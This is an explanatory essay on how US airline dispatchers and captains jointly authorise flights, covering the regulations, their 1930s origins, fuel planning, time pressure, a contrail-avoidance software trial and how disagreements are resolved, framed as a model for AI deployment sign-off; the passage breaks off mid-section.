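# Joint Operational Control: How Airline Dispatchers and Captains Share the Decision to Fly, and What It Implies for AI Deployment Sign-off

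## The two-signature rule and where it came from

A scheduled airline flight in the United States cannot leave until its captain and a dispatcher both agree that it can go safely. The dispatcher is a licensed airline employee who works in an operations center that may be several states away from the captain and the aircraft. For an evening flight from Chicago to Denver, for example, the dispatcher works out the route, the fuel and where the flight could land if Denver's weather turns bad. The captain and the dispatcher must both sign a document called the dispatch release, which states the conditions under which the flight may operate.

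So the dispatcher on the ground and the captain in the cockpit have the same power to stop a flight, even though their employer earns its money by flying. Companies that build AI models face a similar decision each time they deploy one. They have to settle whose agreement they need and whether any one of those people can stop the release. Airlines have had a rule for this since the 1930s, and most of it fits into a few short paragraphs of regulation.

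### Who answers for what

In US aviation law, the airline is the "certificate holder", because it operates under a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator. The captain is the "pilot in command". "Operational control" means authority over starting, conducting or ending a flight. The airline holds that authority, and the dispatcher and the captain exercise it for each flight.

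The central text for domestic flights is section 121.533 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, one of the Federal Aviation Administration's *Responsibility for operational control* rules. Its first paragraph makes the airline responsible for operational control, and the later paragraphs do not relieve it of that responsibility. The captain and the dispatcher are "jointly responsible for the preflight planning, delay, and dispatch release" of the flight. Their other duties are separate. The dispatcher monitors the flight's progress, passes on information the crew needs for safety, and cancels or redispatches the flight (sends it on under a new plan) if it cannot operate safely as released. The captain commands the aircraft and crew during flight time and is responsible for the safety of everyone and everything aboard.

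The clause on cancelling applies when either the dispatcher or the captain considers the flight unsafe. A dispatcher who thinks conditions are fine must still cancel or replan if the captain disagrees.

Section 121.535 sets out nearly the same duties for "flag" operations. The Federal Aviation Administration's proposed rule *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026) describes domestic operations as scheduled flights that begin and end in the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. Flag operations are scheduled flights out of the country, between two foreign points, or between Alaska, Hawaii or a territory and somewhere else.

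Charter flights fall under "supplemental" operations, in which the airline negotiates the time and place of departure with the customer. For these flights, section 121.537 makes the captain and the airline's director of operations jointly responsible for starting, continuing, diverting and ending the flight. The director may delegate the work but keeps the responsibility, and the airline must list in its manual everyone it authorizes to exercise operational control. The people who do this work on the ground, often called flight followers, need no dispatcher certificate, whereas the captain of a scheduled flight shares the decision with a separately licensed dispatcher.

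Dispatchers often describe themselves as "50 percent" responsible for a flight, and the Airline Dispatchers Federation's introduction to the job, *The other half of the flight deck*, also describes the dispatcher's part as half of the joint responsibility. Sections 121.533 and 121.535 give no fraction, and the figure is slightly misleading. It leaves out the airline, which is responsible for operational control throughout. It also suggests that the duty is divided, when "jointly" is more naturally read to mean that each signer answers for the whole release. The sections do not settle how a court would divide the blame after a crash.

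### What a dispatcher has to know

A second signature adds little if the second person cannot judge the plan, so Part 65 of Title 14 sets eligibility, knowledge, training and skill requirements for dispatchers, who must be at least 23. Candidates usually complete at least 200 hours of instruction and then take an FAA exam, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *While you’re in the air, pilots’ key partners may be working from home* (2022), a New York Times story that also put the number of dispatchers nationwide at nearly 3,200. The written test covers regulations, weather, navigation, air traffic control procedures, and aircraft loading and performance. Candidates must also pass a practical test on a large airliner type. Dispatchers must carry their certificate on duty and show it to federal accident investigators or the police on request.

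Much of this goes back to the first federal standard, *Airline Dispatcher Rating* (1937), issued by the Bureau of Air Commerce, then the aviation regulator within the Commerce Department. Applicants had to be 23 then too. They sat a written examination on the airline rules, the loads and fuel consumption of at least one airliner, radio, navigation and a great deal of meteorology. They also had to use a series of Weather Bureau maps, drawn every six hours, to forecast the conditions that would matter to a flight. The pass mark was 70 percent in every subject. A separate rule barred dispatchers from dispatching flights over any route they had not flown in the previous 90 days.

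According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Airmen certification*, an informal task force of airlines, unions and academics concluded in the early 1990s that the standard's requirements had not kept up with technology and that the agency's offices were interpreting them inconsistently.

### The crashes of the 1930s

Airlines had dispatchers before there was a license for the job. The airlines borrowed the word "dispatcher" from the railroads, and by the early 1930s their dispatchers were talking to pilots by radio about weather and progress. *History of Aircraft Dispatchers in the United States* (Laster, 2023) reconstructs two accidents that showed how much could depend on these dispatchers.

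On December 28, 1934, the pilot of American Airlines flight 166 called the company's dispatcher from Syracuse and got clearance to turn back to Albany. Neither man knew that a winter storm had moved north into the flight's path. Ice broke off the radio antenna and choked an engine, and the aircraft came down in trees. Everyone survived. The Bureau blamed the airline for not having a competent dispatcher on duty. Laster is less harsh and suspects the weather reporting of the time, which seems fair, since the pilot didn't know about the storm either.

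The second accident killed five of the thirteen people aboard, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. On May 6, 1935, a Transcontinental & Western Air (TWA) DC-2 was flying to Kansas City at night with a faulty radio. The captain had chosen to depart because the forecast was for clear skies. The dispatcher told the flight to continue because another TWA aircraft had just landed at Kansas City, but in the next half hour the weather there fell below the landing limits. By then the DC-2 had less than 45 minutes of fuel. The nearest emergency field, in Kirksville, Missouri, was 120 miles away and also below limits, and the next airport was 250 miles away and out of reach. The captain tried for Kirksville, and the plane hit the ground while descending through cloud.

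Dispatchers' own histories treat the Cutting crash as the origin of their authority, yet a government inspector later testified to the Senate that the captain and the dispatcher had both approved flying on into the weather with a defective radio. The *History of Airline Operational Control* from PAFCA, a dispatchers' union, traces the dispatcher regulations of November 1937 directly to the crash, through the congressional investigation. The link is plausible, but the regulations came two and a half years later, after many other crashes, including eleven in 1936 by Laster's count. The Cutting accident was probably the most famous cause rather than the only one.

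Before the government acted, TWA's president, Jack Frye, introduced a written flight plan with named alternate airports and made about a dozen of the airline's best pilots chief dispatchers. Some of their predecessors had come up from clerical jobs and could not properly interpret what they were reading. TWA's reasoning, according to the trade magazine *Aviation* in August 1937, was that a trained person away from the "immediate stress and strain of flying the airplane" could work things out in a way the pilot could not. In a paper of October 13, 1937, TWA's Larry Fritz wrote that plans went ahead once the pilot had judged the flight safe and the dispatcher was "of the same opinion".

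Dispatchers at busy airports had also been directing air traffic, and each wanted their own airline's flights to be on time. On June 6, 1937, the Bureau took over the traffic control centers. It left airline employees to judge whether a flight should go at all, though they also wanted flights to be on time.

### 1937, not 1938

The original documents suggest that the two-signature rule predates the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which is usually credited as its source. The usual attribution appears, for instance, in the Airline Dispatchers Federation's introduction to the job, which puts "1938" next to the word "Codified".

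The Bureau of Air Commerce's *Scheduled Airline Rules (Interstate)* (1937), which took effect on November 1, 1937, already contained the two-signature rule in nearly its modern form. No scheduled flight could start without a dispatcher's authority. The pilot and the dispatcher (or station staff with the dispatcher's current authority) had to sign a clearance form, and only if the pilot and dispatcher each thought that the flight "may be made with safety". If one dispatcher refused a flight, the pilot could not ask another. The Airline Dispatchers Federation's *Celebrating Airline Dispatcher Day* (2024) also gives the 1937 date and marks November 1 as the birth of the profession.

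The legal basis for the rules changed in 1938. On May 31 the Commerce Department reissued its aviation rules, including the dispatcher standard, under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, according to the Bureau of Air Commerce's *Airline Dispatcher Rating* (1938). U.S. Congress' *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) followed on June 23 and created a new regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Authority. By August the existing rules were back in force under the new law with some changes, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1938). The Act mattered a great deal for accident investigation and for the regulator's independence, but the joint decision had already been binding for more than seven months when the Act passed.

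The rule also did not stop two people from agreeing on a bad flight. On the night of November 29, 1938, a United Air Lines dispatcher in Oakland first accepted a forecaster's advice not to send a DC-3 down from Medford, Oregon. After a three-way telephone call with the captain and the Medford station manager, the dispatcher and captain agreed to go. The crew got lost amid bad radio signals, ran out of fuel and came down in the Pacific near Point Reyes, and five people died. The dispatcher who had taken over at midnight did not try to find out how much fuel was left until an hour after the flight was due. Investigators recommended, among other things, that the regulator define dispatchers' duties.

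Airlines took the mutual veto seriously. By 1940 American Airlines required the captain and the flight superintendent, its name for the dispatcher, to agree completely before takeoff. A writer of the time summed up the policy: "Either man can cancel a flight on his single authority."

Charter airlines stayed outside this system for another generation. After the Second World War, many of them flew without dispatchers and left the planning to the crew. Laster lists five of their accidents between 1946 and 1954, which killed 67 people, and argues that adequate dispatching could have prevented every death. That is hard to know, since one of the five involved an overloaded cargo aircraft, and airlines with dispatchers made loading and planning errors too. Seven more accidents in 1960 and 1961 killed 255 people and led to a congressional investigation. The separate charter rule dates from November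 1963, when the FAA began requiring these carriers to have either certificated dispatchers or an approved flight following system, with the captain and the director of operations sharing control.

The government published the current section numbers on December 31, 1964, as part of a general recodification. The FAA amended section 121.533 in 1996, and the section still appears in *Flight Operations* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of the code.

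### Dispatching from home and the 2024 statute

For decades all of this rested on regulations. On May 16, 2024, Congress put part of it into statute as section 44748 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code (*Aircraft dispatching*). Nobody may serve as an airline's dispatcher without the FAA certificate. Every airline must keep enough dispatchers on duty to maintain operational control of each flight at all times, and must protect its dispatch centers against physical and computer intrusion. It may dispatch only from those centers, unless an emergency makes one unusable, in which case it can work from another location for up to 14 consecutive days without the FAA's approval. The section does not mention the captain, so the joint decision still rests on FAA regulations, which the agency can amend by rulemaking.

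The ban on remote dispatching came out of the pandemic. In March 2020 the FAA began to consider letting dispatchers work from home, reasoning that the risks were no greater than those of catching COVID-19 in a crowded center. SkyWest and Republic, two regional airlines that fly for the large carriers, got permission that summer. It covered 20 percent of dispatchers at first and later up to 60 percent, according to *Prohibition of Remote Dispatching* (2026), a comment from the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of transport unions.

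The objections were mostly about working conditions. An operations center has backup generators, secure networks and colleagues who notice if a dispatcher falls ill, while a home has slower internet and more distractions. The Transport Workers Union, which represents Republic's dispatchers, also gave the FAA two cases. In one, a pilot circling over Albany in bad weather could not reach the dispatcher for 30 minutes. In the other, a dispatcher in the center worked well past the ten-hour limit because the relief dispatcher, who was at home, could not get online. The FAA investigated and replied that Republic had complied with the rules on operational control.

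Republic answered its critics by pointing to new technology, training, backup arrangements and close work with the FAA. SkyWest said remote work was a very small part of its dispatching and had protected its staff's health. Another argument for remote work was that a small airline that can hire people who live far from its offices can employ more dispatchers and give each of them fewer flights. The Transport Workers Union (2025) called the practice a way to save money.

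The Federal Aviation Administration knows of no accident connected with remote dispatching and concedes that it cannot estimate the benefit of a ban. But the practice was small. The union estimated in 2022 that about eight Republic dispatchers worked from home on a typical day and handled about 150 flights, or roughly 55,000 a year. Airline accidents are so rare that a few years without one would be likely at that scale even if dispatching from home were noticeably less safe. The case for the ban therefore rests more on how the work is done, and on the two incidents the union reported, than on accident counts.

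The FAA proposed its own matching rule in May 2026. It would also require airlines to tell the agency within 24 hours when they use an emergency location. It would cost nothing, since no airline was dispatching remotely by then. The rule was still listed as a proposal in mid-September in the Federal Aviation Administration's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), but the statutory ban does not depend on the rule.

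## Preparing and signing the release

The dispatcher who plans that evening flight from Chicago to Denver has to finish an hour or more before departure, probably while watching fifteen or twenty other flights. The captain then gets a nearly complete plan, so how much the captain's signature adds depends on how the dispatcher makes the plan and how much time each of them has to review it.

### Building the plan

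Section 121.593 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* prohibits anyone from starting a domestic flight unless a dispatcher "specifically authorizes" it. A general approval of the day's schedule would not be enough. The only exception is an aircraft that lands at an intermediate stop listed in its release and leaves within an hour.

Before releasing a flight, the dispatcher must be "thoroughly familiar" with the reported and forecast weather along the route (section 121.599). On charter flights that duty falls on the captain, but the captain of a scheduled flight gets the weather largely from the dispatcher. Section 121.601 requires the dispatcher to pass on every available report and forecast of weather that may affect safety, such as thunderstorms, clear-air turbulence and sudden wind changes near the ground, along with any problems at the airports or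 with navigation equipment. Airlines nearly always fly on instruments, and for those flights section 121.613 requires reports or forecasts showing that the destination weather will be good enough to land in at the expected arrival time. Section 121.629 forbids the dispatch if either the captain or the dispatcher expects icing that might make the flight unsafe, even if the other disagrees.

Among routes that avoid bad weather, the choice depends mostly on cost. *How Airline Dispatchers Manage Flights*, a 2019 task analysis by Huang, Nneji and Cummings, describes planning software at one large airline that shows dispatchers several routes with their costs already calculated. Altitude also affects cost. In *Operationalizing Contrail Avoidance*, a presentation for the Airline Dispatchers Federation, Makings (2022) gave the example of an Airbus A350 crossing the Atlantic, whose best altitude was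 39,000 feet. Flying at 33,000 feet instead would burn another 8,520 pounds of fuel, worth about $5,000.

A domestic flight also needs an alternate, an airport where it can land if it can't get into its destination. Section 121.619 waives this requirement if the clouds will be no lower than 2,000 feet above the destination airport and visibility will be at least three miles for at least an hour before and after the expected arrival. If the forecast is marginal at both the destination and the first alternate, the dispatcher must name another.

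The aircraft must also be airworthy, though not everything on it has to work. "Almost every airplane has broken items," according to Huang and colleagues. The minimum equipment list, which the FAA approves for each airline's aircraft, specifies what may be out of service at departure and on what conditions. Equipment that is essential in all conditions cannot go on the list. A defect can change the rest of the plan, for instance by increasing the fuel burn. The crew must have access to the list and to the record of defects before takeoff (section 121.628), so the captain can check this part of the plan against the aircraft itself.

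Weight is harder to determine because people keep adding to it. *Managing Variability* (Munro and Mogford, 2018), a NASA study of dispatchers at work, found that they often begin with the load planners' estimate of the "zero fuel weight", which covers the aircraft and everything on it except fuel. The final figure may arrive only after the cabin door has closed. The total weight must stay below the lowest of several limits, which depend on the takeoff runway, the aircraft's performance along the route, its maximum landing weight and the landing distance available. The people who supervise the loading prepare and sign a separate form, the load manifest, so the captain and the dispatcher also rely on a third person's figures.

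### A fuel plan in numbers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fuel supply* rule for domestic flights, section 121.639, requires an airliner to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, then fly to and land at the most distant required alternate airport, and then fly for another 45 minutes at normal cruising consumption.

Suppose the flight to Denver will burn 10,000 pounds on the way. The forecast is poor, so the dispatcher names Colorado Springs as the alternate, which would take another 2,000 pounds. The aircraft burns 5,000 pounds an hour in cruise, so 45 minutes comes to 3,750 pounds. The dispatcher adds 1,500 pounds for contingencies. (These figures are invented, but the proportions are reasonable.)

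| Fuel | Pounds | Legal minimum or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago to Denver | 10,000 | Minimum, though the amount depends on the chosen route, altitude and forecast winds |
| Denver to Colorado Springs | 2,000 | Minimum, because the forecast requires an alternate |
| 45 minutes in cruise | 3,750 | Minimum |
| Contingency | 1,500 | Partly judgment |
| **Total at takeoff** | **17,250** | |

The first three lines add up to 15,750 pounds, and nobody may dispatch the flight or take off with less. Fuel for taxiing to the runway is extra. If the flight used its whole contingency allowance and then had to divert, it would land at Colorado Springs with 45 minutes of fuel left.

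Contingency fuel is partly a regulatory requirement. Section 121.647 requires whoever computes the fuel to consider the forecast wind and weather, expected traffic delays, one instrument approach with a possible missed approach at the destination, and anything else that may delay the landing, but it doesn't specify how many pounds to add for each. If controllers are already holding Denver arrivals for 15 minutes, the dispatcher has to plan for that delay, which uses about 1,250 of the 1,500 pounds and leaves only 250 for surprises. On a quiet evening, most of the 1,500 pounds would be fuel the dispatcher chose to add as a precaution.

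The dispatcher also has some discretion over the alternate. In good weather the flight would not need one, and the three-part minimum would fall to 13,750 pounds. A dispatcher who distrusted the forecast could still add an alternate.

For jets on flag operations outside the 48 contiguous states, the rule usually replaces the 45 minutes of fuel with fuel for 10 percent of the trip time plus 30 minutes of holding, so longer trips require a larger reserve.

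Filling the tanks for every flight would resolve most of these questions, but fuel is heavy. Suppose the loaded aircraft weighs 130,000 pounds without fuel and may weigh at most 148,000 at takeoff, and the planned fuel leaves 750 pounds to spare. If the gate agents then board a few more passengers with their bags, adding 800 pounds, the aircraft is 50 pounds too heavy, and some load or fuel has to come off. Captains and dispatchers sometimes disagree about extra fuel.

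### What the release contains

This work produces the dispatch release. Section 121.687 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows it to take any form but requires at least the aircraft's identification number, the trip number, the departure, stopover, destination and alternate airports, the type of operation (instrument or visual, for example) and the minimum fuel supply. For some long flights on routes far from any airport, the release must also state the maximum diversion time. The latest weather information available when the captain and the dispatcher sign must be in the release or attached to it. The captain carries a copy to the destination, and the airline keeps one for at least three months.

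Airlines put much more into the release than is required. Munro and Mogford distinguish the release from the flight plan, the part sent to air traffic control with the proposed route. The releases they describe also cover payload, postponed repairs, performance limits, fuel calculations and official notices about airports and airspace. But the required contents include no record of what either signer checked or any doubts they resolved. An inspector reading the release a month later could see what the two signers agreed to, but not how they reached agreement.

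The dispatcher sends the release to the captain and to the load planners and ramp staff, who also use it. Fuel trucks can't get their orders until it arrives. So the captain may still be reading the plan while other people are carrying it out. The captain can accept the release or ask for changes, in a telephone briefing with the dispatcher or by text message from the cockpit. One of the most common requests is for more fuel.

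### Who must believe what

Section 121.663 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility for dispatch release*, requires the airline to prepare a release for each flight from information that a dispatcher supplies. The captain and the dispatcher may sign it "only if they both believe that the flight can be made with safety". The dispatcher may delegate the authority to sign a particular release, but not the authority to dispatch.

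The natural reading of "both" is that each signature depends on the beliefs of the captain and the dispatcher. So a captain who knows that the dispatcher has doubts should not sign, however good the plan looks from the cockpit, and neither should a dispatcher who knows that the captain has doubts.

Section 121.663 also requires the captain and dispatcher to believe that the flight is safe, in addition to complying with the rules. A plan with 15,750 pounds of fuel might satisfy every formula above, but the flight cannot leave on that plan if the captain is not convinced it is safe. A plan with only 15,000 pounds would be illegal even if both of them believed it was safe. The section does not require a refusal to be reasonable, or the person refusing to give reasons. This makes the veto strong, but it also means that the rule offers little help in telling a good refusal from a bad one.

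The delegation sentence may be the most useful part for anyone designing their own approval process. A dispatcher in Dallas can't physically sign a form at a gate in Tulsa, so someone at the gate may sign on the dispatcher's behalf. The 1937 rules had a similar provision for station staff. The dispatcher can't delegate the decision, so a dispatcher must have judged the flight safe before anyone signs for them. The permission also covers only "a particular flight", so a standing instruction to sign everything would not qualify. The captain has no similar permission to delegate signing.

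### Signing on a screen

Few airlines now need a handwritten signature at the gate. The FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), its guidance for airlines and inspectors, allows electronic signatures if the airline's operations specifications (the detailed terms on which the FAA lets it operate) authorize them. A captain can also acknowledge and accept the release by voice. The FAA's *Electronic Signatures, Electronic Recordkeeping, and Electronic Manuals* (2024) contains the technical standards and describes one acceptable way to comply, but allows others.

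Electronic signing is useful because a paper form can't reach a captain who has already boarded, and a revised release needs a new agreement quickly. But tapping a screen takes the same effort whether the captain has studied forty pages or none. The FAA guidance lets a signer express "receipt and concurrence" in a single act, although receiving a document is different from agreeing with it. It also treats a signature as agreement to all the terms of the release, including any the signer skipped.

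The FAA explains joint responsibility as a way to reduce decision errors through "close coordination". But a dispatcher and a captain can comply with section 121.663 by signing electronically, without speaking to each other. That is probably fine on a clear day over a familiar route, but less so when the dispatcher had a doubt about the weather and settled it alone, because the captain then sees only the dispatcher's conclusion.

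Timing is another weak point. The release must contain the latest weather available when the dispatcher and captain sign, a requirement that works best if they sign at about the same time. If the captain signs 40 minutes after the dispatcher, a new forecast may have come out in between. A well-designed system would show the captain what had changed.

People also signed paper forms without reading them. Electronic signing removes mostly the delay and awkwardness of paper, which gave people a little time to notice something.

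### How much time there is to look

Two studies give some idea of how dispatchers spend their time. For the NASA study, Munro and Mogford observed 15 dispatchers, chief dispatchers and air traffic coordinators at three major US airlines over five months. The participants had between 3 and 35 years of experience as dispatchers. Munro and Mogford combined interviews, photographs, video and the dispatchers' own notes, and drew their themes from this material rather than from hypotheses set in advance. This kind of method is good for learning how people work, but not very good for measuring how often anything happens.

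Planning is much messier than the steps above suggest, because weather, route, alternates, notices and fuel all affect one another. When one changes, the dispatcher has to go back to the others. Dispatchers revisited fuel most often. The flight-tracking tables had an average of 27 columns per flight, and the only sign that an aircraft's estimated weight had changed was a different number in one of them. Dispatchers learned to copy the old weight into the notes column so they could spot the difference later, but they still had to remember to check.

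Dispatchers also padded the figures to avoid recalculating. At one airline, load planners added 1,000 pounds to the weight estimate before sending it, and dispatchers then added another 1,000. This usually saved work, but on a flight near its weight limit, someone had to work out how much of the padding was still there.

The three airlines wanted domestic releases 60 to 90 minutes before departure and international ones two hours before, and dispatchers' performance reviews took these deadlines into account. Some airport staff telephoned when a release was only five minutes late.

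Huang and colleagues come closer to giving actual times. Two researchers spent three days at the operations center of an airline with more than 800 aircraft, interviewing staff and watching six dispatchers for two hours each. A domestic dispatcher there usually handled 30 to 45 flights in a nine-hour shift, with no scheduled breaks. The airline considered 45 to 48 flights difficult for one person to manage safely and efficiently. Planning took 2 to 15 minutes for a domestic flight and two and a half to three hours for an international one. An international dispatcher might plan only four flights in a shift.

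A dispatcher who handles 30 to 45 flights in nine hours has an average of 12 to 18 minutes for each. That time has to cover planning the flight, following it in the air and answering calls about it, as well as a lunch break. The dispatcher might get three to five calls on a good day and more than a hundred in bad weather, and so has the least time for each plan on the days when plans need the most thought. Dispatchers also have less time than the average suggests when several releases are due together.

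These are rough estimates from one airline, and the paper describes its data on frequency and duration as limited. Two minutes may be reasonable for a dispatcher who has just planned three other flights into the same city and already knows the weather there. Fifteen minutes could be less adequate than that during a thunderstorm, with the phone ringing.

Dispatchers know that they are short of time. One told the NASA researchers, "If I can't consider everything, I can at least put on more fuel." This is sensible because extra fuel helps with delays, headwinds and diversions, but it doesn't help with a closed runway that the dispatcher overlooked.

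Both studies followed dispatchers, so the evidence on captains is indirect. A captain has the advantage of considering one flight instead of forty, but has at most an hour or so between release and departure, and must also prepare the aircraft. That realistically leaves time to question the dispatcher's plan, but not to make a second one. The captain is also checking a finished plan that contains the dispatcher's forecasts and fuel calculation, and shared sources and software can lead both people to the same mistake.

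The fuel requests show that captains do more than sign. But the NASA researchers also found that most captains were quite consistent in how much extra fuel they requested, and that dispatchers tracked this and included each captain's usual amount from the start. This is considerate and saves a recalculation. It also makes the request look more like a personal habit than a check of that flight's plan, and gives the captain one less reason to call.

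### When software proposes the plan

A trial at American Airlines shows how dispatchers respond when software offers them an optional plan. The trial tested ways to avoid contrails and wasn't about safety approval. Contrails are ice clouds that form behind aircraft and trap heat, especially at night. In *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance*, Sankar, Dean and colleagues (2026) describe working with the airline, Google and the makers of the airline's flight planning software to feed a machine-learning forecast of contrails into that software.

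The trial ran for 17 weeks, from January to May 2025, on overnight flights from the United States to Europe. Every two or three weeks the researchers randomly assigned each pair of cities to a treatment or a control group. In both groups they counted only flights whose ordinary plan would cause contrail warming above a set threshold. For those in the treatment group, the software produced an extra plan that weighed contrails against fuel and other costs. The dispatcher saw this plan beside one or more ordinary ones and could release either kind. A colored border drew attention to the flight. Taking part was voluntary. In the control group, neither dispatchers nor pilots knew their flights were part of the trial.

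Dispatchers released the contrail plan for 190 of the 1,232 eligible flights in the treatment group, or 15.4 percent, and only 112 flew it as planned. The paper reports those 112 as 7.8 percent of eligible flights, but its own counts give 9.1 percent. Satellite images showed 62 percent less contrail formation on those flights than in the control group. The reduction across all eligible flights in the treatment group was only 11.6 percent because most of them flew an ordinary plan.

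The 15 percent reflects more than dispatchers' judgment of the plans, so it isn't proof that they scrutinize what a computer gives them. Some of the reasons they gave in interviews do suggest real judgment. They turned plans down because of turbulence, or because the plan had the aircraft climbing and descending in mid-ocean, which they and the crews preferred to avoid. Other reasons had little to do with the merits of the plan. The software's convenient tools for following the standard Atlantic tracks didn't work with the contrail plans, and dispatchers said they used fewer contrail plans when they were busy. Acceptance also varied widely from one dispatcher to another.

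More importantly, the same software produced the ordinary plans, so a dispatcher who declined a contrail plan was usually choosing the software's more familiar plan rather than a human one. Busy dispatchers tended to take the default, which here was the ordinary plan. If the screen had shown only contrail plans, the same dispatchers might well have released most of them. Sankar and colleagues expect that contrail avoidance might work better if every plan offered took contrails into account. That may be better for the climate, but it also means that an approval rate reflects how a system presents its proposals more than how carefully anyone reviews them.

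The trial also did not test whether dispatchers can catch a bad plan. Testing that would require mixing faulty plans with good ones in a simulator and counting how many faulty ones the dispatchers missed.

Dispatchers released 78 plans that crews did not fly as planned. The paper doesn't separate captains' decisions from air traffic control and changes in the weather, so we can't tell how often captains overruled the software. The researchers suggest showing contrail information to pilots as well, so they can see why a plan contains an odd climb.

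The dispatchers could have used more information too. They often adjust the software's plans by hand, which suggests that they read them. But their screens showed the contrail regions only from above, without altitude. In two or three cases, a dispatcher edited a contrail plan in a way that took the aircraft through the region it was supposed to avoid, and then released it.

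## Resolving a disagreement before departure

Suppose the captain of the evening flight to Denver reads the release 50 minutes before departure and thinks the planned fuel is too low. The aircraft is due to take off with 17,250 pounds. But controllers are holding Denver arrivals for 15 minutes, which will use all but 250 pounds of the contingency fuel, leaving enough for three minutes. The captain calls the dispatcher and asks for 2,000 pounds more, enough for 24 minutes of flying. The dispatcher thinks the plan is safe as it is.

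Most calls like this probably end quickly, with a new fuel figure or an explanation that satisfies the captain. When one doesn't, the regulations are very little help.

### No tie-breaker

Section 121.663 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires both signers, the captain and the dispatcher, to believe the flight is safe. It contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement, and nobody has a deciding vote, so the aircraft stays at the gate unless both sign. A captain who left anyway would also violate section 121.593, which requires a dispatcher's specific authorization for the flight.

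FAA guidance adds some protection from pressure for the two signers, but no way to settle a disagreement between them. In its 2016 guidance on operational control, the FAA warns airlines that business objectives must not override the safety concerns of the captain or the dispatcher. It also says that people without operational control must not use their authority in ways that impede those who have it. The FAA's handbook for its inspectors has a similar warning about pressure in the chapter *Operational Control for Air Carriers*, which survives in a draft archived in 2012. The chapter's general section, which applies to all types of airline, has no procedure for a deadlock, and a separate section covers dispatch systems.

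Section 121.533 of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules requires the dispatcher to cancel or replan a flight that either the dispatcher or the captain considers unsafe. One line in the 2016 guidance seems to conflict with this. Its list of dispatch functions includes delaying a flight if "the Aircraft Dispatcher and PIC" think it can't be conducted safely, which, read literally, would mean that both must agree to a delay. Guidance can't override a regulation, so the literal reading can't be right. The line is more likely a loose paraphrase of their joint responsibility for delays, which an FAA (2010) legal interpretation also describes.

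According to the FAA, an airline's managers may also cancel a flight without consulting the dispatcher, before its release, because of weather, air traffic or a lack of resources. So the airline, the dispatcher and the captain can each keep the aircraft on the ground, but none of them can order it to leave.

A captain also cannot sign under protest. FAA lawyers take the captain's signature to mean that the captain believes the flight can be made safely, so a captain who signs and then emails the chief pilot to say that the flight is unsafe has signed improperly.

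Charter flights have the same default. Under the eCFR's *Flight release authority* rule, the captain may sign the release only if both the captain and the person the airline has authorized to exercise operational control believe the flight is safe. But on these flights that person is the director of operations or someone acting for the director, so the senior manager a captain might otherwise complain to is a party to the dispute. The captain can still refuse, though refusing a superior must be harder than refusing a dispatcher.

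A tie-breaker in the regulations, such as letting the chief pilot decide, would replace the dispatcher's veto with an escalation right, meaning a right to take an objection to a superior, who may reject it. Without a tie-breaker, though, one mistaken or stubborn person can strand a planeload of passengers. The usual defense is that a wrong departure could kill people, which is far worse than a wrong refusal that leaves them in Chicago for the night. This argument is strong when the dispute is about whether to fly at all, but weaker when the captain and dispatcher both want to go and disagree about the plan.

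### From a phone call to a cancellation

The FAA leaves the details to the airlines. Their manuals must include procedures for coordinating dispatch, and their training must cover communication and decision-making, with realistic scenarios. US airlines rarely publish these manuals, but the captain and the dispatcher usually compare information first and then try to change the plan. If that fails, they usually consult someone more senior, and if they still can't agree, they delay or cancel the flight.

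The captain and dispatcher compare information first because many disagreements come from differences in what each person knows. The captain may have just heard from an arriving crew that delays are growing, or the dispatcher may have a newer forecast than the one attached to the captain's copy of the release. Rosenkrans (2016), in the Flight Safety Foundation article *Operational Control*, lists miscommunication and having too many tasks at once among the problems that stand out in US dispatchers' voluntary safety reports. Either person may also have a wrong number. The FAA handbook chapter notes that software can produce a faulty plan from faulty inputs, and tells inspectors to make sure that airlines have procedures for crews and dispatchers to check plans for accuracy.

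A single fact can settle an argument about an alternate airport. The same chapter gives the example of Bozeman, Montana. When the wind there changes from easterly to strong westerly, the minimum cloud height for using the airport as an alternate rises from 600 to 1,200 feet, and the minimum visibility from one and a half to three and a half miles. A captain who objects to Bozeman and a dispatcher who defends it may be assuming different winds.

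Information can also change the legal status of a request. If the captain knows that Denver arrivals are now holding for 30 minutes, the request for extra fuel becomes more than a preference, because the dispatcher is legally required to plan for expected delays.

If the captain and the dispatcher still disagree after reviewing the facts, they can change the fuel, the route, the alternate or the departure time. Many airlines also have a chief dispatcher on the floor and a duty pilot on call, who may know the airport better, find another aircraft, approve leaving some cargo behind or calm things down. However, if the captain or the dispatcher doesn't believe the flight is safe, neither of these people can supply that belief for them. The FAA's guidance describes management's role in the operations center as support for the dispatcher. A duty pilot who says "I'd take it" has given the captain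 an opinion to consider.

*Operation Control*, a manual text that the website Aviation Lesson reproduces without naming the operator, gives a more explicit procedure. Its vocabulary, such as "Commander" for captain, suggests an airline outside the United States, so it is one operator's procedure and not evidence of US practice. The captain and the dispatcher must make every effort to resolve a disagreement. If they can't, "the most conservative course of action shall prevail". They may ask the flight support manager and the director of flight operations for advice. If they still can't agree and the flight is late or canceled as a result, both must send the director a full written report explaining the disagreement. This procedure applies until the brakes are released for takeoff, after which the captain has the final decision.

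The managers in this text only advise, so the operator has kept both vetoes. The written reports are a good idea because they preserve both accounts, which a dispatch release doesn't. But the captain and the dispatcher have to write them only if their disagreement delays or cancels the flight. If one of them gives in and the flight leaves on time, the director may never hear about the disagreement, although those are probably the cases a safety manager would most like to read about. Giving in also saves both people some paperwork.

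### Refusing to go and disputing an amount

The captain of the Denver flight might be asking for 2,000 more pounds of fuel because he or she believes the flight is unsafe with 17,250. In that case, neither the captain nor the dispatcher may sign the release until something changes. But the captain might believe the flight is safe with 17,250 pounds and simply prefer 19,250, and could then legally sign for the lower figure.

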